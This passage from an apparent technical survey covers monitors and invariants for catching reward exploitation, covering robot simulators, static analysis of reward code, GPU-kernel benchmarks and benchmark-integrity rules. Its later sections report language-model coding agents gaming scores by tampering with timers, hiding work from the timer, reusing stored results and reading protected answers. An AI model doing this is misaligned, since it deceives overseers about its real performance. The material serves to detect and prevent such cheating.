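The overlap rule is the closest of these to an invariant such as d ≥ 0, and it came last. It does not directly test such a monitor, because an engineer would normally set the tolerance for one task and one simulator, not for 120 tasks at once. Still, an engineer who moves a monitor to new tasks should expect to set its tolerances again.

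These percentages also reflect only whether the reviewers saw physically implausible motion. An agent is exploiting the simulator only if it gains from that motion. If 30% of alarms are real faults and the agent gains from, say, one fault in five, only 6% of alarms indicate exploitation.

### An invented example of base rates

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when exploitation is rare. As an invented example, suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes and exploits the simulator in 50 of them. The monitor catches 90% of the exploits and raises an alarm in 2% of the other episodes.

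- True alarms: 50 × 0.9 = 45.
- False alarms: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199.
- Share of alarms that indicate exploitation: 45/(45 + 199) = 18%.

The false alarms include real simulator faults that earned the agent nothing, such as the flying can. The share of alarms that are false changes greatly as exploitation becomes more common, even though the monitor stays the same.

| Exploits in 10,000 episodes | True alarms | False alarms | Share that indicate exploitation |
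|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

A single alarm early in training is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, whereas alarms in half of all episodes are hard to explain by chance. The change is hard to notice early. The total rises from about 204 alarms in the first row to 244 in the second, which is only about twice the normal variation between two batches of this size.

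Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few exploits. If the monitor caught every exploit, the share in the second row would rise only from 18% to 20%. If it raised alarms in 0.1% of clean episodes instead of 2%, the share would rise to 82%. An engineer can remove some of the false alarms by setting the tolerance above the simulator's normal drift.

Acting on alarms during training can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. Withholding the reward from 199 of 9,950 clean episodes wastes about 2% of the data, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of keeping 45 exploits out of training. False alarms do more harm if they are concentrated in one part of the task. On the can task, 37 of 90 episodes contained an ejection, so a filter like the one in IndustReal would discard 41% of the data. A penalty would be worse, since it would teach the agent to keep the can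 away from the basket.

### Telling exploitation from accident

Four comparisons could help an engineer decide whether an agent has learned to exploit a fault. No study has used all four on an agent during training.

| Comparison | If the agent exploits the fault | If the violations are accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per contact, early and late in training | They become more frequent | They stay about as frequent |
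| A scripted policy on the same task | It causes fewer violations | It causes about as many |
| Average reward after repairing the fault | It falls | It stays the same or rises |
| New attempts from just before a violation | The violation usually recurs | The violation often doesn't recur |

The number of violations per episode can be misleading because an agent that gets better at a task also reaches the difficult parts more often. Suppose an untrained arm touches the other part in 10% of episodes, and 5% of those contacts cause a violation. That gives 50 violations in 10,000 episodes. If the trained arm makes contact in 90% of episodes and the same 5% of contacts cause a violation, the number rises to 450. Dividing by the number of contacts removes this effect.

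Comparing the policy with a script also controls for the task's difficulty. On the can task, an ejection occurred in 18 of 60 scripted demonstrations (30%) and 37 of 90 LingBot-VA episodes (41%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also used different starting layouts, because RoboTwin scores a policy only on layouts where the demonstration succeeds.

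The most direct test of exploitation is to check whether the reward depends on the violation, but one episode isn't enough to show this. LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 episodes that contained an ejection, and 10 of these became failures when the researchers replayed them with the speed limit. In some, the can had probably flown up and landed back in the basket. Those 10 successes depended on the fault, but the fault had also prevented 21 others. Overall, this correction raised the policy's success rate on the five tasks from 83.1% to 87.3%. An exploiting agent's success rate would fall instead. In the running example, an agent that earns its reward by forcing the parts into each other would lose nearly all of it once the contacts are repaired.

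Lucky successes still matter during training, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever the agent did before a reward. If an accident increases the agent's reward on average, it can become an exploit. The ejections in RoboTwin usually make the agent fail, so training should discourage them, but a task that rewarded height or speed might encourage them.

The repair itself can distort the result. When the researchers replayed LingBot-VA's recorded commands with the collision constant corrected, 27 of 197 successes without any flagged event became failures, because the correction slightly changed ordinary grasps and the recorded commands no longer fitted. In another test, they kept the speed limit on for whole episodes and let the policy choose new actions. Success at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, although only 2 of the original 20 episodes had contained an ejection.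 An engineer who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the policy depended on the fault.

A short limit applied just before the violation avoids most of this problem. As a control, the researchers also applied it to 133 episodes without an ejection, and it changed none of the outcomes. The other option is to correct the fault itself and run the policy in new episodes. With the fault corrected, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and no ejections occurred.

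The last comparison in the table is whether the agent can repeat the violation. In one test, the researchers replayed 21 failed can episodes until one second before the ejection, then let the policy take over with the fault still present. The policy succeeded in 10 of them, and the researchers found that the normal variation in its actions often avoided the ejection. A learned exploit should cause the violation more reliably. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state would repeat an accident exactly, so to test one, the engineer would need to vary the starting position slightly.

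These tests need not slow training much if the engineer runs them only after an alarm. In the invented example, replaying every flagged episode once would add 244 episodes to 10,000. Recording can slow training more than replaying does. SimuGuard made episodes in LIBERO take 23% longer, and in RoboTwin's simulator it added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computation to each physics step. A training monitor could avoid much of this delay by storing only the seed and the motor commands, if the simulator reproduces an episode exactly from them.

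The monitor should keep running after the engineer has confirmed and repaired an exploit, because the agent may find another. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But when the physicists stopped their carbon atoms from sharing a single point, the search found a new arrangement that broke a different law.

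## How many false alarms do stated assumptions remove?

A monitor takes work to build and raises false alarms of its own, but the invariants it checks remove static alarms before training. In the running example, the invariants remove every static alarm. But the example is artificial, and each of its alarms has a matching invariant, so it can't show how many alarms would disappear from real reward code.

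Nobody appears to have measured how many false alarms stated assumptions remove when analyzing reward functions. A direct test would run one analyzer twice on a collection of published reward functions, with and without stated invariants, and count the false alarms each time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a static checker to compute rewards, by scoring programs that a language model has written, rather than to analyze reward functions. The nearest evidence comes from analyzers for flight software, device drivers and ordinary applications.

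### Excluding inputs that cannot occur

An assumption removes a static alarm by shrinking the set of inputs the analyzer has to consider. *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010) gives a very small example from the tool of the same name, a sound analyzer for C programs. The example program copies the position of a switch from an ordinary integer into a one-byte variable, and Astrée warns that the number may not fit. The switch has only eight positions, so the engineer declares that the value lies between 0 and 7, and the alarm disappears. Astrée also warns that the sum of two constants is too large for its variable. That alarm is genuine, and no fact about the switch removes it.

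Ranges alone are often not enough to remove false alarms. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes code that sets a flag B to true if X is 0, and later divides by X only if B is false. Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 10. The division is safe, but an analyzer that stores the range of X separately from the value of B doesn't record that X is nonzero when B is false, so it raises a false alarm. The engineer can't remove the alarm by declaring a narrower range, because X can be 0. Astrée avoids the alarm by keeping one range of X for each value of B.

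Flight software counts external events, and an analyzer that uses only intervals warns that every counter could overflow. Removing these warnings requires both an assumed limit on running time and a relation between each counter and the clock. Astrée asks the user for the longest running time and tracks the relation, which holds because the program counts each event at most once per clock tick. In a later Airbus project, Delmas and Souyris (2007) declared a maximum of 3.6 million ticks, which is 10 hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. A counter that rises by at most 1 per tick then stays far below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion.

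The same reasoning could apply to reward code that stores a count. If a function pays a bonus of 0.1 for every part placed so far, and the robot can place at most one part per step, the bonus on any step of a 200-step episode cannot exceed 20. To prove this, the analyzer needs both the episode length and the limit of one part per step.

Most of the facts Astrée established about the program in the 2003 study were relations. For the main loop, the facts included 16,500 ranges of single variables, 25,400 relations between a variable and the clock, and 38,300 relations between two variables. Some of the relations were probably unnecessary, since Astrée tracked them within 2,600 small groups of variables and only 400 of these groups made the result more precise.

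### Alarm counts on flight software

Blanchet and colleagues refined Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could in principle treat every alarm as false. The analyzer they started with gave 1,200 false alarms on their main program, which had 132,000 lines. The refined analyzer gave 11, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. They estimated that even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, checking the false alarms by hand in software with several hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

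The engineers had to declare only the ranges of a few hardware registers and the maximum running time about the environment. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the fall from 1,200 false alarms to 11 to their refinements of the analyzer, so it doesn't measure the effect of the declared ranges.

The program in the Airbus project had about 200,000 lines, and each analysis took about six hours. Before the first run, the engineers declared the maximum number of ticks and the ranges of all the inputs that hardware could change. They also declared that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1.

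| Stage | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| First run, with the input ranges already declared | 467 |
| After a new option for analyzing loops | 327 |
| After separate analysis of each position in a table | 11 |
| After work on the remaining alarms | 0 |

The new option makes Astrée enlarge ranges less often when it analyzes loops. Astrée enlarges any range that keeps growing during the analysis of a loop, so that the analysis finishes in a reasonable time. In one widely used function it did this too often, and the output's range came out 200 times as wide as the input's. The engineers couldn't fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added the option.

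The next improvement concerned a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. In the table the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1. Astrée had treated the two positions as unrelated, so it could not rule out equal entries and a division by zero. The engineers set it to analyze each position separately, which removed 316 alarms, some in that function and others in code that used its results.

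One cause can therefore produce hundreds of alarms. Several possible errors can also produce only one alarm, as Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. If a program computes 1/X twice and X might be 0, Astrée reports only the first division, because it assumes that the program stops there if X is 0. Alarm counts are thus a rough guide to how many separate facts the analyzer was missing.

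Neither project reports a run without the declared ranges, so we don't know how many false alarms the ranges removed. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the website of the university group at ENS that created the tool, lists missing facts about the environment as one cause of false alarms but gives no number. Both projects show that an engineer can state every input range correctly and still face hundreds of false alarms. Better analysis also helped with space software. In *Space Software Validation using Abstract Interpretation*, Astrée and another new tool gave no false alarms on a case study from the safety software of the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft.

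### Assumptions that a tool infers

Research on Windows drivers comes closer to measuring the effect of assumptions, because it compares the same verifier with and without them. A driver receives values from the operating system and from library code that the verifier can't see. If the verifier allows those values to be anything, it reports many failures that could never happen. Das, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Angelic Verification*, built a tool that looks for reasonable assumptions to rule these failures out:

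1. The verifier looks for a run of the program that breaks a property.
2. The tool looks for a simple condition on the unknown values that would prevent this run, such as "these two pointers refer to different objects".
3. If it finds an acceptable condition, it adds the condition to its assumptions and goes back to step 1.
4. If it finds none, it reports the failure to the user.

Das and colleagues tried this on 18 driver-property pairs. A Microsoft tool that relies on detailed hand-written models of the operating system had already found defects in 13 of them.

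| What the verifier knows about the environment | Reports | False alarms | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 25 | 5 |
| Inferred assumptions | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Inferred assumptions and a short, correct startup routine | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The inferred assumptions removed all 25 false alarms, but they had to cover more than one kind of fact. With only assumptions about which pointers were different, 5 false alarms remained, and with only assumptions about the variables that track the property, such as a count of locks, 3 remained. Searching for assumptions raised the total computing time from about 12 minutes to 3.7 hours.

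In a larger test, the researchers checked ten Windows modules, totaling 321,000 lines, for uses of null pointers. With no assumptions about the environment, the verifier gave 396 reports, most of them false. With inferred assumptions, it gave 104, of which 11 were false. Six of those 11 came from a bug in the software that translated the C code for the verifier, and the other five disappeared when the researchers described some missing library functions. The tool also found 80% of the defects that another Microsoft product had reported. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues later added the method to Microsoft's own driver checker (*Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, 2020).

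Like these drivers, reward code gets its inputs from software that the analyzer can't see, so missing facts about the environment could plausibly cause a large share of its false alarms too. The percentages probably don't carry over, because most of the driver alarms concerned pointers and locks, while reward code mostly does arithmetic.

### When an assumption is too strong

The four missed defects in the middle row show the risk of inferring assumptions. In one example based on the drivers, a routine releases a lock twice, acquires it once, and then checks that the count of locks is above 0. The count starts at 0, so it ends at −1 and the check fails. But the tool isn't given the starting value, so it infers that the count began at 2 or more and raises no alarm. With the short startup routine, which sets the count to 0, the tool reports the defect.

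An engineer can make the same mistake by hand. Suppose someone working on the running example wants to prove that the reward never exceeds 50, and assumes that the parts stay at least 20 mm apart. The first term is then at most 1/0.03, or 33.3, and the other two add at most 1.6, so the proof succeeds. But the task is to bring the parts together, and the reward is about 100 when they touch, so the assumption has removed a true alarm. A monitor would reveal the mistake as soon as the gap fell below 20 mm. Without one, the engineer would be left with a false bound.

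One of the last 11 alarms at Airbus shows that a sensible assumption can be too strong. The program checks that two hardware readings are each at least 25, then divides by their sum. Astrée's analysis allows for the hardware changing these readings at any moment, including between the check and the division, and Delmas and Souyris judged the alarm genuine. Declaring that the sum is at least 50, as an engineer might after seeing the check, could therefore hide a real error. Reward code could have the same problem if it checks a gap and then reads it again from a simulator that is still running. Copying the gap once and using the copy for both the check and the division avoids this.

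Das and colleagues' tool can reject an assumption as too strong if it would make part of the program unreachable. For example, if the program contains a branch for null pointers, the programmer evidently expected some, so the tool may not assume that there are none. This check accounted for 6 of the 11 valid defects that the tool found and the other Microsoft product had missed. In reward code, a line that returns 0 when d is negative would be a similar sign that someone had seen the parts overlap. An engineer who wants to assume d ≥ 0 should first find out why that line is there.

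Astrée checks its users' declared facts less strictly, accepting each one without proof and warning only if it can show that the fact is always false. But it lists every declared fact in its report, so engineers know what to recheck when the program or its environment changes.

### How often assumptions fail in practice

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015) measured how often the assumptions of one analyzer, Clousot, are false when the program runs. Clousot takes shortcuts, such as ignoring overflow, to reduce false alarms and save time. The researchers used the `assumed` notation described earlier to write 11 kinds of assumption into the code of six open-source projects, then ran the projects' own tests.

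Clousot analyzed 978 methods (program routines). In 326 of them, or 33%, it made none of these assumptions, so the researchers counted its analysis as sound. Many of these methods did little more than read or set a value. The tests reached 396 of the other 652, and at least one assumption failed in 55 of those, or 14%. This rate ranged from 2% to 26% across projects.

Christakis and colleagues then inspected the methods that contained the 70 violated assumptions and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a violation. Often the false assumption made no difference to the result. For instance, if two variables refer to the same object, changing the object through one of them is harmless as long as the method doesn't use the changed value afterward.

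That is encouraging for people who use Clousot to find bugs, but all the tests passed, so the developers had already fixed any errors the tests could reveal. The researchers partly allowed for this by considering every path through each method, including paths the tests had not taken. The result is weaker evidence about reward code, because a test suite doesn't search for high-reward violations as a learning agent does.

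A raw count of violations can also be misleading. In BCrypt.Net, a password-hashing library, the assumption that integers do not overflow failed more than 102 million times. All of these failures came from four statements in one loop, where the programmer had turned off overflow errors. The programmer apparently expected overflow there, so the assumption was wrong and the program was working properly. If an invariant fails constantly in a simulator that otherwise works well, the engineer should likewise suspect the invariant first.

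### Is documented unsoundness good enough?

Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues defend shortcuts like Clousot's in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015). They knew of no realistic tool for analyzing whole programs that didn't deliberately ignore some possible behaviour, because covering everything soundly is often impractical. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs any text as code, so a sound analyzer that can't predict the text must assume it could do anything. The programmer then learns almost nothing from the result, which can also take too long to compute. They propose the word "soundy" for an analysis that covers most of a language soundly but ignores a few specific features, and they ask researchers to state those features and measure the effect of ignoring them. An earlier Java tool by Kiniry, Morkan and Denby similarly warned users wherever its reasoning might be unsound.

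Kästner and colleagues argue against unsound analyzers, which can stop finding bugs while many remain, so a run that finds none doesn't show that the program is free of them. Airbus used Astrée to prove that certain errors could never occur. A tool that skips difficult code is of little use for that purpose, however well its developers document what it skips. Astrée also shows that sound analysis can work on large industrial programs, but it only accepts programs that don't allocate memory while running or use unbounded recursion, and many ordinary programs rely on these features.

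Most reward functions are short and consist mainly of arithmetic, which makes them more like flight software than a web page. An analyzer should therefore account for rounding and NaNs in them. The simulator is too complicated to analyze in the same way, so it makes more sense to state assumptions about it, particularly if a monitor checks them.

Livshits and colleagues warn that calling an analysis sound except for certain features doesn't help the reader if nearly every real program uses those features. A reward bound that holds "as long as the parts do not overlap" has the same weakness in a simulator with soft contacts. It may not cover the steps on which the robot touches something, which are often the steps that earn the most reward. Adding a tolerance for overlap to the invariant solves this problem but can bring back the static alarm.

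### Exchanging static alarms for runtime alarms

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the reward in the running example never exceeds 120. The task involves pressing the tool against the other part with 100 newtons, which causes an overlap of 2 mm under MuJoCo's default settings. As before, with a tolerance of e metres, the proved limit on the reward is 1/(0.01 − e) from the first term plus about 1.6 from the other two.

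| Tolerance on the gap | Proved upper limit | Static alarm? | Runtime alarm during normal pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 112.7 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 mm | 119.3 | No | Yes |
| 2.5 mm | 135.0 | Yes, limit above 120 | No |
| 10 mm | none | Yes, division by zero | No |

With a tolerance of 10 mm, the analyzer has to allow d = −0.01, which makes d + 0.01 equal to 0. The division-by-zero alarm from the analysis of all inputs then returns, even though the gap invariant is still on the list and the monitor still checks it.

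No tolerance avoids both kinds of alarm, because the proof requires a tolerance of about 1.5 mm or less and normal pressing requires at least 2 mm. The static alarm at 2.5 mm is also a true alarm, since a 2 mm overlap makes the first term 125. An engineer who narrowed the tolerance to silence it would hide a real problem with the bound and get a runtime alarm every time the robot pressed hard. It would be better to accept a limit of 130, which a tolerance of 2.1 mm satisfies, or to change the reward code.

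Other static alarms are false, but removing one with an invariant can introduce many false alarms at runtime. If the parts never come close to a 10 mm overlap, the input that triggers the original division-by-zero alarm cannot occur. The invariant d ≥ 0 removes that alarm, but the monitor must then check the gap at every step, and it may report harmless overlaps of a millimetre or two.

Static and runtime alarms take different work to resolve. To explain a static alarm, the Airbus engineers worked backward through the program until they found where a range suddenly grew, which could take a long time, but they had to do this only once for each cause. A false runtime alarm can return in any episode, and most runtime alarms may be false if exploitation is rare. But each runtime alarm comes with a state and an action that an engineer can replay.

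Engineers can also investigate static alarms by running the code. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) trains a program to sort an analyzer's warnings into true and false, and lets it request a fuzzing run when the static evidence is unclear. For reward code, the engineer would also need to run the simulator, because fuzzing the reward function alone can't show which gaps occur.

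Some false static alarms can be removed without any new runtime check. Airbus removed 456 alarms, leaving 11, by improving the analysis, without using any further facts about the aircraft. An analyzer that tracks the relation between speed and height can likewise give a tighter limit on the bonus v + h without an extra invariant. Engineers should therefore try to improve the analysis first and add invariants only for the alarms that remain. An invariant such as the joint limit is then worth adding, since ordinary motion rarely comes near its tolerance. The gap invariant is a poor choice if the robot has to press hard, unless the engineer also makes the contacts stiffer or changes the reward.

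## Hardware limits and integrity rules as invariants for coding agents

Hardware limits are attractive invariants when language models are rewarded for writing fast code, because a real computer can't run faster than its hardware allows, whereas a physics simulator can break the laws of physics. If a program appears to beat the limit, either the measured time is wrong, the program skipped some of the work, or the limit rests on a false assumption.

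KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems. In each, a model receives code written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and must write a faster version for a graphics processor (GPU). The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new program's. False speedups are common on such tasks. On GSO, another benchmark for making code faster, Shetty and Jain (2025) found that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000, although the programs were not faster.

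### The shortest possible running time

A GPU program does arithmetic and moves data to and from the chip's main memory. Suppose it needs F arithmetic operations and moves B bytes, on a chip that can do at most P operations and move at most W bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least B/W. The chip can do both at once, so the two times needn't add up, but the program cannot finish before the longer one has passed:

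t_min = max(F/P, B/W).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example, the product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100:

- Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion operations per second, they take at least 0.138 ms.
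- The program reads two matrices and writes one, at 2 bytes per number. That makes 3 × 4096² × 2, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, moving them takes about 0.03 ms.

The limit is therefore 0.138 ms. Real programs never use the chip perfectly, so the lab suggests that even a time close to the limit may be worth investigating.

The largest possible speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the hardware's minimum time. On KernelBench's own square matrix product, PyTorch takes 3.81 ms on an H100. The problem's 32-bit inputs double the time needed to move data to 0.06 ms, but the arithmetic still takes longer. If the program may use 16-bit arithmetic, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms, so the speedup cannot exceed 3.81/0.138, or 27.6.

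For simpler operations, data movement sets the limit. ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, which takes almost no arithmetic, but the program must still read every number and write every result. KernelBench's ReLU problem has 4096 × 393,216 numbers of 4 bytes each, so the program moves about 12.9 billion bytes. An H100 needs at least 3.8 ms for that, and PyTorch takes 6.97 ms, so the largest possible speedup is about 1.8 times. Yet Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a program by GPT-5.5 that passed the standard ReLU tests with a reported speedup of 374 times. They used an H200, which has faster memory than an H100, but not by the factor of about 200 needed to explain that result.

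### From a speed limit to a reward bound

As long as the invariant holds that the running time is at least t_min, the speedup is limited, and the reward formula converts that limit into a bound on the reward. For example, *AMDKernelVault* gives a reward of 0.375 × (log₂ s)² for a speedup of s, capped at 1.5. Without the cap, the invariant would still limit the speed reward for the matrix product above to 0.375 × (log₂ 27.6)², or about 8.6.

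The cap makes the reward safer but hides evidence of a broken invariant, as clipping did in the running example. An impossible speedup of 374 gets the same reward of 1.5 as a real speedup of 4. Neither this cap nor the one in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* is based on a hardware limit. An engineer could keep such a cap and check the speedup against the hardware limit before capping the reward.

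### Assumptions behind the limit

A result beyond the limit shows that some assumption has failed, but an assumption can also fail without pushing the result past the limit. Often the most important assumption is the precision of the arithmetic. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) calculated two limits for KernelBench's matrix product on an H100 with its clock locked at 1,500 MHz. One assumes TF32, a format that rounds 32-bit numbers so that the chip can multiply them faster, and the other assumes 16-bit arithmetic.

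| Precision of the arithmetic | Time for arithmetic | Time for data movement | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 0.367 ms | 0.060 ms | 0.367 ms |
| 16-bit | 0.183 ms | 0.060 ms | 0.183 ms |

If an honest program uses 16-bit arithmetic and takes 0.2 ms, a monitor that uses the TF32 limit will raise a false runtime alarm. The 16-bit limit avoids this but lets more cheating go undetected. For example, a program that uses TF32 and skips a third of the work could finish in 0.245 ms without triggering an alarm. Choosing between the limits involves the same tradeoff as setting the tolerance on a robot's gap.

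The limit also depends on clock speed. The H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, at which arithmetic takes 24% less time than at 1,500 MHz. If the monitor assumed the lower speed and the chip ran at the higher one, legitimate programs could appear to run faster than the limit allows. Hari and colleagues therefore lock the clock during their measurements.

The limit on data movement assumes that the data come from main memory. If an earlier run has left some of the data in the chip's cache, a small and much faster memory, a program can beat the limit without cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) enforces the assumption by clearing the cache before every timed run, much as the Midas simulator enforces non-overlap.

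Some legitimate programs also need fewer operations than the formula assumes. Lin and colleagues calculate their limits from the sizes of the matrices, not their values, so a program that takes advantage of repeated values might beat the limit fairly. A better algorithm can also beat it. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two matrices with seven half-size products instead of eight. Using it once removes about an eighth of the multiplications, although the extra additions take some time.

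### Limits in SOL-ExecBench

Lin and colleagues, at NVIDIA, built a benchmark of 235 GPU programming problems from 124 AI models. Their tool, SOLAR, calculates each limit automatically:

1. It runs the PyTorch code and records every operation and the size of its inputs.
2. It rewrites each operation as a formula over matrix entries, from which it can count operations and bytes. When it meets an unfamiliar operation, a language model proposes the formula and SOLAR compares its output with PyTorch's.
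3. It applies the equation for t_min, assuming that the program keeps intermediate results on the chip where possible.

For one problem, a matrix product followed by an addition, the program must move about 126 MB. On a B200, a newer chip that moves 8 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 ms, so that is the minimum runtime.

The benchmark's score shows how much can depend on such a limit. If T is the program's time, L the hardware limit and T_b the time of a reference program, the score is

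S = (T_b − L)/((T − L) + (T_b − L)).

When T_b is greater than L and T is at least L, both terms in the denominator are non-negative and the second equals the numerator, so the score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for a program that matches the reference and 1 for one that reaches the limit. But the formula allows scores above 1 if the reported time falls below the limit. The table gives invented examples with L = 50 and T_b = 80 microseconds.

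| Reported time | Score |
|---|---|
| 80 µs | 0.5 |
| 50 µs | 1 |
| 40 µs | 1.5 |
| 25 µs | 6 |
| 20 µs | division by zero |
| 10 µs | −3 |

The running example has the same fault near an overlap of a centimetre. The fault is milder with a slower reference program. If T_b were 200 microseconds, no reported time could raise the score above 1.5. Lin and colleagues state both assumptions, and if either fails, they review the limit and inspect the program for cheating. They use the score to evaluate programs rather than to train a model, but anyone who used it as a reward would need to do the same check or clip the score.

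They also ran an AI system on all the problems and rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%. These rejections came from other checks during the run and from a language model that reviewed the code, so they don't measure how well the hardware limit works.

| What the checks caught | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise arithmetic than the problem allowed | 259 | 6.4% |
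| Tampering with the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden from the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored results in place of new calculations | 67 | 1.6% |

Three rarer kinds account for the rest. A hardware limit could miss many of these. For example, less precise arithmetic actually makes code run faster, and a limit that allows for 16-bit arithmetic would not flag it.

### Most cheating stays below the limit

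Hari and colleagues tested this more directly in a study of µCUTLASS, a compact language for writing GPU programs. They gave three OpenAI models up to 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench problems, in several set-ups, and flagged any program whose time was more than 10% below the 16-bit limit. For the matrix product, this meant any time under 0.165 ms. A language model also reviewed each program, using the calculation of the limit as a description of the work the program should do. A third check excluded programs that only called existing library functions, because these programs were valid but did not meet the task's requirements.

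The hardware limit caught few programs because most of those that cheated weren't fast enough to exceed it. Together, the checks excluded between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up. In one set-up, the checks excluded 306 of GPT-5.2's attempts, and the rest had an average speedup of 2.85. Without the language-model reviewer, the reported average would have been 5.34.

Even the inflated figure is physically possible. The hardware would allow an average speedup of 7.46 on these problems, so a model could more than double an honest average of 2.85 without reaching the limit. The reviewer is a language model, so the excluded attempts aren't all confirmed cheats, but the gap is large enough to show that a hardware limit can't be the only check.

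The reviewer also found that once a model had discovered a shortcut on a problem, it tended to reuse that shortcut in later attempts. The models weren't being trained between attempts, but they could build on their earlier programs. Stopping the first exploit may therefore prevent many later ones.

Telling the models not to cheat did not reliably reduce cheating. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* adds rules against exploitation to every agent's prompt. Hari and colleagues tried similar instructions with GPT-5-mini in four set-ups. Attempts that the reviewer labelled as cheating fell from 9 to 1 in one set-up and from 35 to 19 in another, but rose from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95 in the other two.

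A slow baseline can also inflate a speedup without any cheating. Zhang and colleagues repeated KernelBench's evaluation with extra hidden tests and with TF32 switched on in PyTorch, as it often is in practice. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so on average its programs were slower than PyTorch. The hidden tests changed the result on 11.6% of problems, but the faster baseline explained most of the fall. No limit on the new program's running time could have revealed the slow baseline, because the program's time was genuine.

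### Checking speed during training

*MusaCoder* (2026) comes closest to using a speed check as a training monitor. It trains a model to write programs for Moore Threads GPUs, and its reward code treats an anomalous speedup as a hard failure, so the program can't earn a positive reward even if it passes the correctness tests. *CANN Bench* (2026) compares programs with hardware limits on Ascend chips, and gives credit for speed only if it observes the submitted program running on the chip.

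Runtime alarms may be more reliable here than in robotics, because exploitation seems to be more common. Suppose 18% of attempts are exploits, as on GSO, and a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 2% of honest attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it raises 1,620 true alarms and 164 false ones, so 91% of alarms indicate exploitation. With the same monitor and only 50 exploits in 10,000 attempts, the share of true alarms was 18%. Catching 90% of exploits is difficult, and a hardware limit alone evidently does not do it.

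### Invariants on the path from agent to score

Other invariants can cover cheating that doesn't beat the hardware. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, state six rules about how an agent's work becomes a score:

- **Observation:** the agent cannot see protected information, such as hidden answers.
- **Authority:** the agent cannot change anything that belongs to the scoring program.
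- **Handoff:** only the files that the task asks for enter the scoring.
- **Provenance:** the score comes from the trusted scoring program.
- **Failure:** a crash, a timeout or malformed output never counts as success.
- **Release and reset:** logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs do not leak protected information or affect a new run.

These rules describe conditions under which the score is worth trusting. Checking them doesn't show whether the agent's answer is good, just as checking that d ≥ 0 doesn't show whether a robot is doing its task.

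Zheng and colleagues wrote the rules into a small formal model of a test, which runs from setup through the agent's work and the scoring to the release of results. A model checker explored every state of this model, looking for forbidden states with the protections on and for counterexamples with particular protections off. It also confirmed that an honest agent could still finish, which guards against rules so strict that nothing satisfies them. This verifies the model, not the software that runs a real benchmark, so BenchShield also has to check that software and each run.

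Before a run, BenchShield reads the task's files and settings and builds a graph of which components can affect which others. It uses the graph to trace the agent's control, protected information, failures, and data left from earlier runs. For example, BenchShield raises a static alarm if the agent's control can reach the scoring program's files.

During a run, BenchShield records events such as file changes, the handoff of the agent's work and the reading of the score. It takes much of this evidence from the software that hosts the test, because the agent's transcript leaves out details such as how the scoring program obtained its inputs. With these records, it can distinguish a task that merely allows cheating from a run in which the agent cheated.

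### How well BenchShield works

To test it, Zheng and colleagues collected 456 runs from three public benchmarks, labelled them by hand, and found cheating in 314 (69%). The collection includes only 55 of more than 23,000 runs from one of the benchmarks, so 69% isn't an estimate of how common cheating is overall. In the median case, the agent first tried to cheat 60% of the way through its run, after doing some legitimate work, so a check only at the start or end could easily miss the attempt.

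Many exploits were chains that broke several rules in sequence. BenchShield identified 77% to 100% of the chains from the task's files alone, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for an earlier tool, BenchJack.

| Benchmark | Complete chains found by BenchShield | By BenchJack | Exact routes found by BenchShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 77% | 23% | 43% |
| SkillsBench | 88% | 25% | 67% |
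| ClawsBench | 100% | 94% | 78% |

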